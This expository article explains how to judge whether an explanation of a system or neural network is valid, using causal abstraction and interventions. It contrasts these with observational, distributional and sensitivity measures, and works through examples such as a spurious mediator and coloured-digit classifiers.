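# Observational agreement, distribution matching, representational similarity, compression and symbolic fit as tests of whether an explanation is valid

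## What has to be true for an explanation of a system to be valid

An explanation of a complex system is a simpler account of how the system produces its behaviour. For example, a physicist can explain the pressure of a gas by its temperature and volume without tracking each molecule. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an account in terms of weights and activations covers all the causal facts and still fails to give people the principles behind the behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, looks instead for an algorithm that people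 can follow and that the network actually carries out.

It is hard to tell whether a network actually carries out the algorithm an explanation describes. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that takes in three numbers and always returns their correct sum. The network might add the first two numbers and then add the third, or it might start with the last two. Both accounts predict every output, so checking outputs cannot tell them apart.

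Researchers often accept an explanation because it reproduces a network's outputs or their statistical distribution, because its variables resemble the network's internal states, because it is short, or because it takes the form of a neat equation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures, including measures of these properties, on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations they already knew. They concluded that measures of these properties "can be useful diagnostics, but not validity criteria". Evaluating that conclusion requires a definition of validity that does not depend on any of the measures. Theirs comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which compares what happens in the system and in the explanation when someone intervenes on both.

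### The system, the explanation and the map between them

Judging whether an explanation is valid involves three objects. The low-level model describes the system in full detail, which for a network means all its neurons and weights. The high-level model is the proposed explanation, with its own variables and rules. The abstraction map connects the two by specifying which low-level variables make up each high-level variable and how their values translate into its value.

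For the adding network, the high-level model might have a variable S for the sum of the first two inputs. The map might assign S to one hidden neuron and specify which sum each activation of that neuron represents. Without a map, the hypothesis is only that "the network adds the first two numbers somewhere", which is nearly impossible to refute because ruling out any particular neuron leaves the others. So a test of validity judges the system, the explanation and the map together.

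Both models are structural causal models, a format that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. Formally, a model is a tuple ⟨U, V, R, F, P⟩. V contains the variables that the model accounts for (the endogenous variables), and U contains those that come from outside it, such as noise (the exogenous variables). R gives each variable's range of possible values, F contains one rule for each variable in V, and P is a probability distribution over U. A deterministic network needs only variables, ranges and rules, and its inputs are the variables that have no causes inside the model.

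An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. For example, do(m = 7) sets m to 7 regardless of its causes and leaves every other rule unchanged. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Let B be 1 if a particular bulb is lit and 0 if it isn't. Removing that bulb implements do(B = 0), but the room may stay bright because of the other bulb or daylight. Setting a variable differs from observing its value. Someone who sees that the bulb is dark may infer that the switch is off, but this inference isn't justified if they have just unscrewed the bulb themselves.

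### A wrong explanation that fits every input

A system has three variables, x, m and y. The input x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other two are set by the rules m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, so m and y both depend on x, but m does not cause y. An investigator who sees m and y rise together might propose a chain in which x causes m and m causes y, with the rules m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5. The rules come from a test case that Méloux and colleagues call the spurious mediator. The abstraction map matches each variable in the explanation to the variable of the same name in the system.

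No input exposes the mistake, because 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 3x + 2. An intervention on m does expose it.

| x | m, in both | y, system | y, chain | y, system, after do(m = 7) | y, chain, after do(m = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At x = 1, the system and the chain both give m = 3 and y = 5. If an investigator sets m to 7 and keeps x at 1, y stays at 5 in the system, because the rule for y does not include m, but becomes 1.5 × 7 + 0.5 = 11 in the chain. At x = 3, the same intervention cannot distinguish the system from the chain, because m would be 7 anyway. In general, the two values of y differ by 1.5 times the distance between the value the investigator gives m and the value m would otherwise have.

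### The consistency condition

The definition of validity generalises this comparison. Write L(do(μ)) for the values that the variables of the low-level model take after an intervention μ, and H(do(ν)) for the values in the high-level model after an intervention ν. Let τ be the abstraction map, which translates interventions as well as values. The explanation is a valid abstraction if

τ(L(do(μ))) = H(do(τ(μ)))

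for every low-level intervention μ that the map can translate. In words, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an earlier form of the condition as two routes that have to end at the same place. For x = 1 and do(m = 7), the route through the system ends at (x, m, y) = (1, 7, 5) and the route through the chain ends at (1, 7, 11). One such mismatch makes the chain invalid. An explanation on which x causes m and y separately, by the system's own rules, ends at (1, 7, 5) by either route and passes every other intervention too.

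If the models contain noise, the equation has to hold for each setting of the noise, and another map has to pair low-level noise with high-level noise. If researchers can't supply that map, they compare distributions of results instead, which is a weaker check.

Testing a network on inputs is a special case of intervention, one that sets the input variables and nothing else. The Stanford AI Lab applies this reading to explanation methods that look only at behaviour. The chain passes all four interventions on x. It also passes any intervention on y, since nothing lies downstream of y in either model. Only an intervention that changes m and leaves y free reveals the error, and tests limited to inputs and outputs don't include one.

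In realistic cases, the map sends many low-level states to one high-level state, and the equation has to hold for all of them. Physicians long treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, and trials of such diets produced contradictory results. A better formula relating total cholesterol to disease would not have helped, because total cholesterol was the wrong variable to use. Interventions that set it to the same level can have different effects on disease.

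The condition applies only to interventions that the map can translate. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total, but setting only voter three's vote has no obvious counterpart in the high-level model. An explanation in terms of groups can therefore meet the condition without predicting what happens when a single vote is set.

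Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the formal requirement in 2017 and called it exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern objected that it was too permissive, because a modeller could choose a probability distribution that hid real differences between two models, and could choose how to translate interventions independently of states. They instead required agreement regardless of the distribution, and derived the translation of interventions from the translation of states, as the equation above does. The strictest notion in their paper is constructive abstraction, which sorts the low-level variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion in the field, and Méloux and colleagues adopt it. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) applies the same requirement, that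 interventions and translations commute, in a framework built on probabilities instead of equations.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapted the theory to neural networks, where a concept is often spread across many neurons that also represent other concepts. They allow the investigator to re-describe the network in new coordinates before clustering, for instance by rotating its activation space. Researchers disagree about how much re-description to allow, since a sufficiently contrived map can make a poor explanation pass.

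### Variables that the explanation leaves out

Few explanations of a network mention every neuron. Unmapped variables are the low-level variables that the map does not assign to any high-level variable. An investigator who leaves them out normally implies that they do not matter to the behaviour being explained. The consistency condition does not check this, because the map translates only interventions on mapped variables.

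Suppose the three-variable system has a fourth variable, r, which is normally 0, and the rule for y is actually y = 3x + 2 + r. The explanation that x causes m and y separately still passes every intervention on x, m and y, but setting r to 4 when x = 1 changes y from 5 to 9. To catch such cases, Méloux and colleagues add a faithfulness test, which disturbs the unmapped variables and checks that the explained behaviour does not change.

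The test needs some care because a variable that an explanation leaves out can still affect the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, that is, whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Their high-level model has one variable for each pair and one for the answer. Four units in the network correspond to nothing in that model, but the pair variables affect the answer only through them. Disturbing those units can therefore change the answer even if the explanation is sound. Méloux and colleagues declare such relay variables "internal" and exempt them from the faithfulness test. This seems right, but investigators ought to make the declaration before the test, so that they can't use it afterward to excuse a variable that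 counts against their explanation.

### Exact and approximate validity

Taken literally, the condition makes an explanation that fails under one intervention in a million as invalid as the chain. For practical work, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a graded version, which requires a measure of distance between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the distances in a single number. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) earlier used the largest distance. It also works out when one can treat an approximate abstraction as an exact abstraction combined with an approximation. Méloux and colleagues' causal abstraction error is an average over sampled interventions, including those on unmapped variables.

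These choices can change the verdict. For the chain, suppose x takes each of its four values equally often and the investigator sets m to 1, 3, 5 or 7 equally often. The average error in y is 3.75. The largest is 9, at x = 0 with m set to 7, where the system gives 2 and the chain gives 11. If only one intervention in ten touches m and the others touch x alone, the average falls to 0.375, although the explanation is the same and the largest error is still 9. A low average error therefore means little unless the reader knows which interventions it covers.

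### Diagnostics and criteria

A test of validity can fail by accepting a wrong explanation or by rejecting a right one. Méloux and colleagues check for both failures. They expect a good measure to assign almost no error to correct explanations and to detect the faults they deliberately built into incorrect ones. A validity criterion is a test that all and only valid explanations pass. A diagnostic is a measure that gives useful evidence about an explanation without settling whether it is valid.

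Observational agreement, the match between predicted and actual outputs on ordinary inputs, gives zero error to both the chain and the correct explanation, so it cannot serve as a criterion for validity. It is still a good diagnostic, although passing it proves much less than failing it. An explanation with the rule y = 3x + 1 fails at the first input, and because inputs are interventions too, that failure proves that the explanation is not exactly valid.

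Some of the other measures lack even this asymmetry, and length is the clearest case. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that leaving a model unchanged counts as an exact transformation, so the complete low-level model is a valid explanation of itself, even though it is as long as the system. Length is therefore not a reason to call an explanation invalid, though it is a good reason to reject an explanation if a person needs to use it.

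### Why interventions set the standard

The case for judging explanations by interventions comes from the philosopher James Woodward. He holds that explaining an outcome means identifying what makes a difference to it, and that a good explanation lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. It therefore gives us, at least in principle, some means of controlling the outcome. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply this to computation. Their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", is that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after the low-level variables are redescribed.

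In the three-variable example, someone who wants to lower y and trusts the chain will lower m, and y will not change. Similarly, someone could edit the component of a neural network that supposedly produces an unwanted behaviour and find the behaviour still there. The standard is unusually practical for networks because an investigator can set any internal value exactly and run the network again, which nobody can do with every cell in a brain.

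Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start instead from what explanations do for people. They argue that a good explanation compresses the observations in a way that lets someone understand them and predict new ones. They also look beyond outputs, calling an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations on a given distribution of data. Read literally, this definition would favour the chain, because its m equals the system's m at every input. They also require a mechanistic explanation to be causal, which counts against the chain, but it is hard to see how anyone could check that requirement without intervening.

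Geiger, Harding and Icard grant that people want more from an explanation than validity. Good explanations suit the goals and limits of the people who use them, and for many purposes the most valuable ones predict what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed yet. Their example is a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. A child who has learned the general algorithm should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A causal analysis of the original task does not guarantee this, because the internal states that play the right causal role for faces may not do so for arrows. An investigator who needs predictions about new inputs has to test them separately.

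## Checking whether the explanation predicts the system's outputs

The simplest way to test an explanation is to run it alongside the system on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of (y − ŷ)², where y is the system's output and ŷ is the explanation's. Its size depends on the units of y, so researchers often report R² as well:

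R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the system's outputs. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact, and 0 if the explanation does only as well as always predicting ȳ.

In the three-variable system from the previous section, y = 3x + 2, so the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 2, 5, 8 and 11. The correct explanation, in which x causes m and y separately, predicts all four outputs. The chain, which wrongly makes m the cause of y, also predicts all four. Both have a mean squared error of 0 and an R² of 1. The rule y = 3x + 1 gets every output wrong by 1, so its mean squared error is 1, but its R² is still high, at 1 − 4/45, or about 0.91.

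If the outputs are categories, the usual measure is label accuracy, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the system give the same label. The explanation's label has to be compared with the system's actual output, not the correct answer. If a network misclassifies a badly written 7 as a 1, a good explanation predicts 1.

Some explanations of networks consist of a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. Researchers score a circuit by disabling the rest of the network, for example by fixing the other components at their average values, and comparing the outputs with those of the whole network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the outputs differ. A circuit error of zero doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation, since even a small network trained on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) can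 contain many different circuits with zero error.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

In the three-variable system, m always equals 2x + 1. Someone who only watches the system never sees m = 7 together with x = 1, so the observations leave open what y would be in that case. Every rule of the form

y = 3x + 2 + c(m − 2x − 1)

fits them perfectly, whatever number c is, because the bracket is always zero. Setting c to 0 gives the system's own rule, and setting it to 1.5 gives the chain's rule, y = 1.5m + 0.5. A million more observations would leave c as uncertain as before, but a single intervention settles it. With x at 1 and m set to 7, the bracket equals 4 and the rule predicts y = 5 + 4c. The system gives 5, so c is 0.

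Different mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour, a problem known generally as equifinality. Méloux and colleagues regard it as a fundamental limitation of every observational measure. Machine learning researchers use a related term, underspecification, when several models fit the same data equally well but rely on different mechanisms. For example, a transformer can predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

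If random disturbances pushed m slightly above or below 2x + 1, an investigator could check whether y moved with it, provided nothing disturbed both m and y at once. In a deterministic neural network, however, the input fixes every internal state exactly, so the missing combinations of x and m appear only when someone intervenes.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers. An observational question is what y is when m happens to be 7. An interventional question is what y would be if someone set m to 7. A counterfactual question is what y would have been if m had been 7, in a particular case where x was 1 and y was actually 5. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the answers at one layer almost never determine the answers at the layers above it, a result called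 the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a causal model picked at random has no chance of being one of them.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that for almost any system, a neural network serving as a causal model of it can reproduce the observational data perfectly and still behave differently under intervention. The amount of information missing from the observational data can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of models in which a description of constant length can cover all the observational answers, while the number of bits needed for the interventional answers grows with the square of the model's size.

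Investigators can still sometimes draw causal conclusions from observations if they make assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out when an investigator can compute the effects of interventions from observational data, given a diagram of what causes what. In some special cases, the diagram isn't necessary. For example, if all the relationships are linear and each variable has its own independent, non-Gaussian noise, observations alone are enough to identify the whole model. But Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that investigators cannot use statistics to verify assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions in general.

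For explanations of networks, the causal diagram is usually part of what is in dispute. The chain, for example, is wrong about whether m causes y. But the theorem limits only what someone can learn from recorded behaviour, and people who study networks can usually intervene on them as well.

Intervening helps only if the investigator settles beforehand what counts as setting m to 7. Otherwise, someone committed to the chain could respond to the result y = 5 by insisting that the experimenter must have disturbed y as well. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that if people use a model's own definition of an intervention to decide which real actions count as one, every model that fits the observations passes every interventional test. In a network, a fixed abstraction map prevents this by specifying which neurons to set and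 to which values.

### Digits whose colour matches their size

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, show how wrong an explanation can be about interventions even when it fits all the observations. Suppose d is the largest share of permitted interventions on which the predictions of any two explanations that fit the data differ. Their theorem, called the observational floor, states that any method that chooses an explanation from observational data alone has an expected error rate of at least d/2 across the permitted interventions for at least one system consistent with the data.

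To prove this, let P and P′ be the two candidates that disagree most. The data would be the same whichever of them was the true system, so the method would choose the same explanation in both cases. Wherever P and P′ make different predictions, the chosen explanation must disagree with at least one of them. Its error rates against P and P′ therefore add up to at least d, so one of them must be at least d/2. If the method involves chance, the same argument applies to its average error. More data lower this minimum error only if they contain combinations of values that were missing before.

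In the three-variable system, the rules with c = 0 and c = 1.5 disagree about every intervention that moves m away from its usual value. So d is 1 and the floor is one half. An investigator who must choose between them from observations alone can't guarantee better results than a coin toss.

Khanzadeh and colleagues studied this in trained networks, using images of three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one, and the correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is 7 and the right digit is 9, the label is 1. The digits are coloured on a scale from green to red, and in the basic training data large digits are always reddish and small ones greenish. A rule based on hue therefore gives each training image the same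 label as a rule based on shape.

The researchers trained standard image classifiers on up to 60,000 of these images and tested them on new images of the same kind. They then edited one digit at a time, recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size, and compared the classifiers' answers with the shape rule's labels.

| Training images | Error on new images, hue always matches size | Error on edits, hue always matches size | Error on edits, 1% of digits have random hues | Error on edits, 10% of digits have random hues |
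|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 0.0% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

When hue always matched size, two hundred times as much data made no difference. The shape and hue rules disagree on 26.6% of the edits, so the classifiers had evidently learned the hue rule, which no training image contradicted. Randomizing the hue of one digit in ten reduced the error on edits to 3.2%, because the training images then included some reddish small digits and greenish large ones. With random hues in only one digit in a hundred, the error on edits fell much more slowly. After 10,000 images it was still 23.7%, while the error on new images was 0.1%, so testing only on new images would not have revealed the problem.

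### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

In a second experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues built 18 networks of this kind to serve as the systems to be explained. In each one, a separate small network processes each digit and ends in a single unit, the percept, and a router passes either the left or the right percept to the output. Only the way each percept depended on shape and hue was unknown. Accuracy on ordinary images did not show whether the intended explanation, based on shape, was correct. The networks that relied on hue scored 100%, higher than any others, yet the intended explanation was off by more than 0.05 in output probability on 32% of the permitted edits to their images.

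The method they propose, Interventional Separation Selection, works by elimination:

1. Start with all the candidate explanations that fit the recorded data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree. The cost reflects how far the intervention departs from the original case.
3. Run it on the real network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
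4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true explanation was among the candidates at the start, no result can eliminate it. Every candidate left at the end must agree with it on all interventions within the limit, including those that nobody ran. In a simplified version with only red and green ink, each of the three percepts could depend on shape, on colour, on both together or on either one, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. No yes-or-no result is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates, so the worst case requires at least six interventions. The method never needed more than six to cover all the edits that change one or two properties of an image.

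With continuous hues, the number of candidate explanations is infinite, so the method stops once the remaining ones agree to within 0.05. Under the tighter of two limits on the permitted edits, it needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to cover about 212 permitted ones. The researchers then ran every permitted edit to check the results. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs in which the true explanation was among the candidates. Each guarantee covers only one image and the edits within the limit, so it falls well short of a complete explanation of the network.

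The method also fails without warning if none of the candidates is right. In three of the 18 networks, the router ignored the pointer's percept and got its information through a separate pathway. The percept and the pathway agreed on every recorded image, so the candidates still fitted the data. As long as the researchers only edited images, the method described these networks' behaviour correctly. Once they also allowed interventions on the percept, 97% of the runs under the looser cost limit ended in a false guarantee. The method runs only the interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it did not test their shared assumption that the percept controlled the router.

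Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Random checks are therefore worth adding, although they may miss rare errors. If an explanation fails on a share ρ of the interventions, it takes about 3/ρ random checks to catch it with 95% probability, or 60 checks if it fails on 5% of them. Ordinary networks do not have a single unit for each digit, so an investigator would first have to find an abstraction map before using the method on them.

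### Tests that vary only the inputs

Recolouring a digit changes only the input, but it was enough to reveal that the classifiers relied on hue. Several measures build on this idea by checking whether the explanation's output responds to each input in the same way as the system's. Méloux and colleagues call them functional measures.

Sobol indices divide the variation in the output among the inputs. The first-order index of input i is

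Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To compute it, one averages the output over all the other inputs for each value of xᵢ, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance. If y = 3x + w, and x and w independently take the values 0 to 3 with equal frequency, x has an index of 0.9 and w an index of 0.1. Further indices measure the effects of inputs in combination. An explanation does well if its indices are close to the system's.

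Infidelity measures an explanation's error near a particular input. The explanation supplies a list of attributions φ, which represent how strongly the output depends on each input feature near that point. An investigator makes many small changes δ to the input and averages the squared difference between the predicted change in output, δ·φ, and the actual change. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, have similar aims. LIME fits a simple model to the system's outputs around one input, giving the nearest points the most weight. SHAP divides an output among the input features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors.

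The chain passes all of these tests. x is the only input, so its Sobol index is 1 in both the chain and the system. Raising x by 1 raises y by 3 in the system. In the chain, it raises m by 2, which raises y by 1.5 × 2 = 3. The infidelity is therefore zero, and LIME gives a slope of 3 in both. SHAP compares the output with the average output, which is 6.5 if the four values of x are equally common. At x = 3, it assigns x a value of 11 − 6.5 = 4.5 in both.

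Improving these measures would not change the result, because they depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Méloux and colleagues call this limitation structural underdetermination. In the networks with the hidden pathway, for example, the explanation correctly predicted the effects of image edits but was wrong about the percept.

Sensitivity measures can miss mistakes that a plain comparison of outputs would catch. The rule y = 3x + 1 responds to x exactly as the system does, so it gets perfect scores for its Sobol index and its infidelity even though all its predictions are wrong. It therefore makes sense to use these measures alongside mean squared error. They are mainly useful for showing which inputs matter, and to show this, the investigator has to change the inputs in ways that break up their usual correlations. If the investigator changes hue and size only together, the test can't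 show which of them the network relies on.

### When agreement on outputs is enough

Sometimes the only question is what a system outputs. An engineer who wants to replace a slow simulator with a fast approximation, for example, may not care whether the two work in the same way. The chain would work well for predicting y from x. Agreement on outputs is the right standard in these cases, as long as the test covers all the inputs that matter.

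If a system has few enough possible inputs, an investigator can test an explanation on all of them. For example, one circuit in Méloux and colleagues' benchmark adds two numbers between 0 and 3 and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has only 32 possible inputs. For some larger systems, formal verification can prove that an implementation meets its specification on every input. Either method can establish that an explanation gives the right outputs, but not that it describes the right mechanism. Méloux and colleagues constructed a faulty explanation of the adder that reverses an internal carry and later compensates for the reversal. It gets all 32 sums right but gives the wrong value for the internal carry.

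If there are too many inputs to try them all, the investigator has to rely on a sample. After n randomly chosen inputs with no disagreements, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 inputs. This bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. The coloured-digit classifiers made no errors on new images with the usual colours, but that result gave no information about images with unusual colours, such as a green 9.

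An exactly valid explanation must pass this test, because passive observation is equivalent to an intervention that changes no variables. An explanation that clearly fails may still be a useful approximation, depending on how large the error is and what the explanation is for.

The check is worth running even if interventions have already given good results, because an explanation can pass those tests and still fail this one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of two models of a decision process that make the same predictions about what happens when someone imposes an action but different predictions about what an observer sees when nobody does.

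A mismatch is harder to interpret if the system involves chance. A correct model of a fair coin, run alongside a real coin, matches it on only half of the tosses on average. For such a system, the investigator has to compare how often the model and the system produce each output, rather than check whether individual outputs match.

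## Checking whether the explanation matches the distribution of outputs

For a random system, comparing individual outputs can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose a system outputs 1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever the input. A correct explanation, which independently outputs 1 or −1 with equal chance, has an average squared error of 2, while one that always outputs 0 has an error of only 1. Investigators therefore compare the distributions of outputs.

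### Three measures of the difference between distributions

Let P(y) be the probability that the system outputs y, and Q(y) the probability that the explanation does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / Q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) compares the system's output distribution, P, with the explanation's, Q. It is the average number of extra bits per output needed to record the system's outputs in a code designed for the explanation's outputs, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. If a coin is fair and the explanation gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.53 bits. D(P‖Q) is infinite if the system ever produces an output to which the explanation gives zero probability.

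The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and 1 bit. If you see an output that is equally likely to have come from the system or the explanation, the divergence is how much you learn, on average, about which one it came from. For the earlier coin example, it is 0.15 bits.

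Both measures require probabilities, but investigators usually have only samples. They often sort continuous outputs into bins and count them. Wide bins hide any differences inside them, while narrow bins may stay empty, which can make the KL divergence infinite. Small samples also inflate the estimate. With 20 bins and 200 outputs, even a correct explanation has an estimated KL divergence of about 0.07 bits on average. The divergence between two batches of the system's own outputs is a useful baseline.

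Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no bins. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for outputs much further apart than the width σ. If y and y′ are independent outputs of the system, and z and z′ of the explanation, then

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

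The result is positive if outputs from the same source resemble each other more than outputs from different sources do. The main choice is the kernel width, σ. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the two coins have an MMD² of 0.126 with σ = 1 but only 0.0016 with σ = 10, because a wide kernel treats heads and tails as nearly the same. If the kernel is too narrow, almost all continuous outputs look unrelated, and detecting a difference requires a very large sample. A common default width is the median distance between pairs of sampled outputs.

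### Which distribution to compare

Suppose an input x is −1 or 1 with equal chance, the system outputs x, and the explanation outputs −x. Both output 1 half the time, so all three measures give zero even though every prediction is wrong. The marginal distribution covers only the outputs, not which input each output goes with.

The joint distribution of inputs and outputs shows which output goes with which input. The system produces only the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the explanation produces only (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They share no pairs, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their joint distributions is 1 bit, the maximum. If the system is random, an investigator can fix one input at a time, run the system and the explanation repeatedly, and compare the two sets of outputs.

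Méloux and colleagues also tested the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures whether an explanation's errors depend on the input. Here the error is 2x, so it depends entirely on the input. But an explanation that is always wrong by the same amount would get a perfect score, so this measure can't replace a comparison of the outputs.

An explanation can match the joint distribution and still get the causal direction wrong. Let X be standard normal, and let Y = 0.8X plus independent, zero-mean normal noise of variance 0.36. The variance of Y is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. In the reversed model, Y is standard normal and X = 0.8Y plus independent noise with the same distribution. Both models give the same joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. Jørgensen and colleagues use a similar example.

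If we observe that Y is 2, we should expect X to be 1.6 on average, whichever model is right. But if we set Y to 2, the mean of X stays at 0 in the true system, because Y does not affect X, while the reversed model predicts a mean of 1.6. The table gives the KL divergence from the true system, in bits, for the reversed model and for a model in which X and Y are unrelated.

| Explanation | Y alone | X and Y together | X after do(Y = 2) | Y after do(X = 2) |
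|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| X and Y unrelated | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 2.1 |

All three explanations match the marginal distribution of Y. The unrelated model also gives the right answer after do(Y = 2), so a match after one intervention is weak evidence too.

### Docking agent-based models

Agent-based models simulate many individuals who follow simple rules. Their builders often accept a model because it reproduces aggregate patterns, such as the number of groups that form. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) introduced the term "docking" for checking whether two such models produce the same results. *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Collins, Koehler and Lynch, 2024) includes docking among nine methods that help validate these models.

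Axelrod built a model of villages on a square grid. The more cultural attributes two neighbouring villages share, the more likely one is to copy a further attribute from the other. A run ends when every pair of neighbours shares either all attributes or none, and the result is the number of distinct cultural regions. A team later adapted Sugarscape, a much larger simulation, to reproduce these results.

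In eleven of twelve comparisons, statistical tests detected no difference between the two models' results. The exception was a 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23. The team traced the difference to the order in which villages acted. Sugarscape gave every village one turn per round, whereas Axelrod's model picked a village at random each time, so some acted repeatedly before others had acted. After the team switched Sugarscape to random selection, the tests detected no difference in any of the twelve comparisons.

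Comparing the distributions exposed a difference in mechanism that the team had thought too small to matter, but eleven of the twelve comparisons passed despite the same difference. Nine of the twelve used only ten runs of each model, and small samples make it easier to pass. On the 20 × 20 grid, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.5. The threshold for a significant difference was 0.304 with 40 runs of each model. With ten runs, it would have been about 0.6, so the gap would not have been significant. Axtell and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested requiring investigators to show instead that the distributions differ by no more than a stated amount.

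Docking also tests agreement only under the conditions that the investigators compare. When the team let the agents in the adapted Sugarscape move, the average number of cultures fell from 21.3 to 1.1. A model that matched the results for stationary villages could easily be wrong about what happens when agents move.

### Scores for circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), so investigators can calculate the KL divergence exactly for each input, without bins or repeated runs. For a circuit, this is a finer measure than the circuit error, which counts only the inputs on which the outputs differ.

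KL divergence is also used to score sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers replace the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure the KL divergence between the network's output distributions with and without the replacement. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) averages this divergence over the network's layers.

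Another common score is loss recovered, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the network's average loss when predicting the next token of real text. L_original is the loss with the internal state untouched, L_reconstructed is the loss with the reconstruction in its place, and L_zero is the loss with the state set to zero. If these losses are 3, 3.2 and 10, the score is 6.8/7, or 97%. Setting the state to zero can raise the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction gets a high score. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the change in loss, L_reconstructed − L_original, which is 0.2 in this example.

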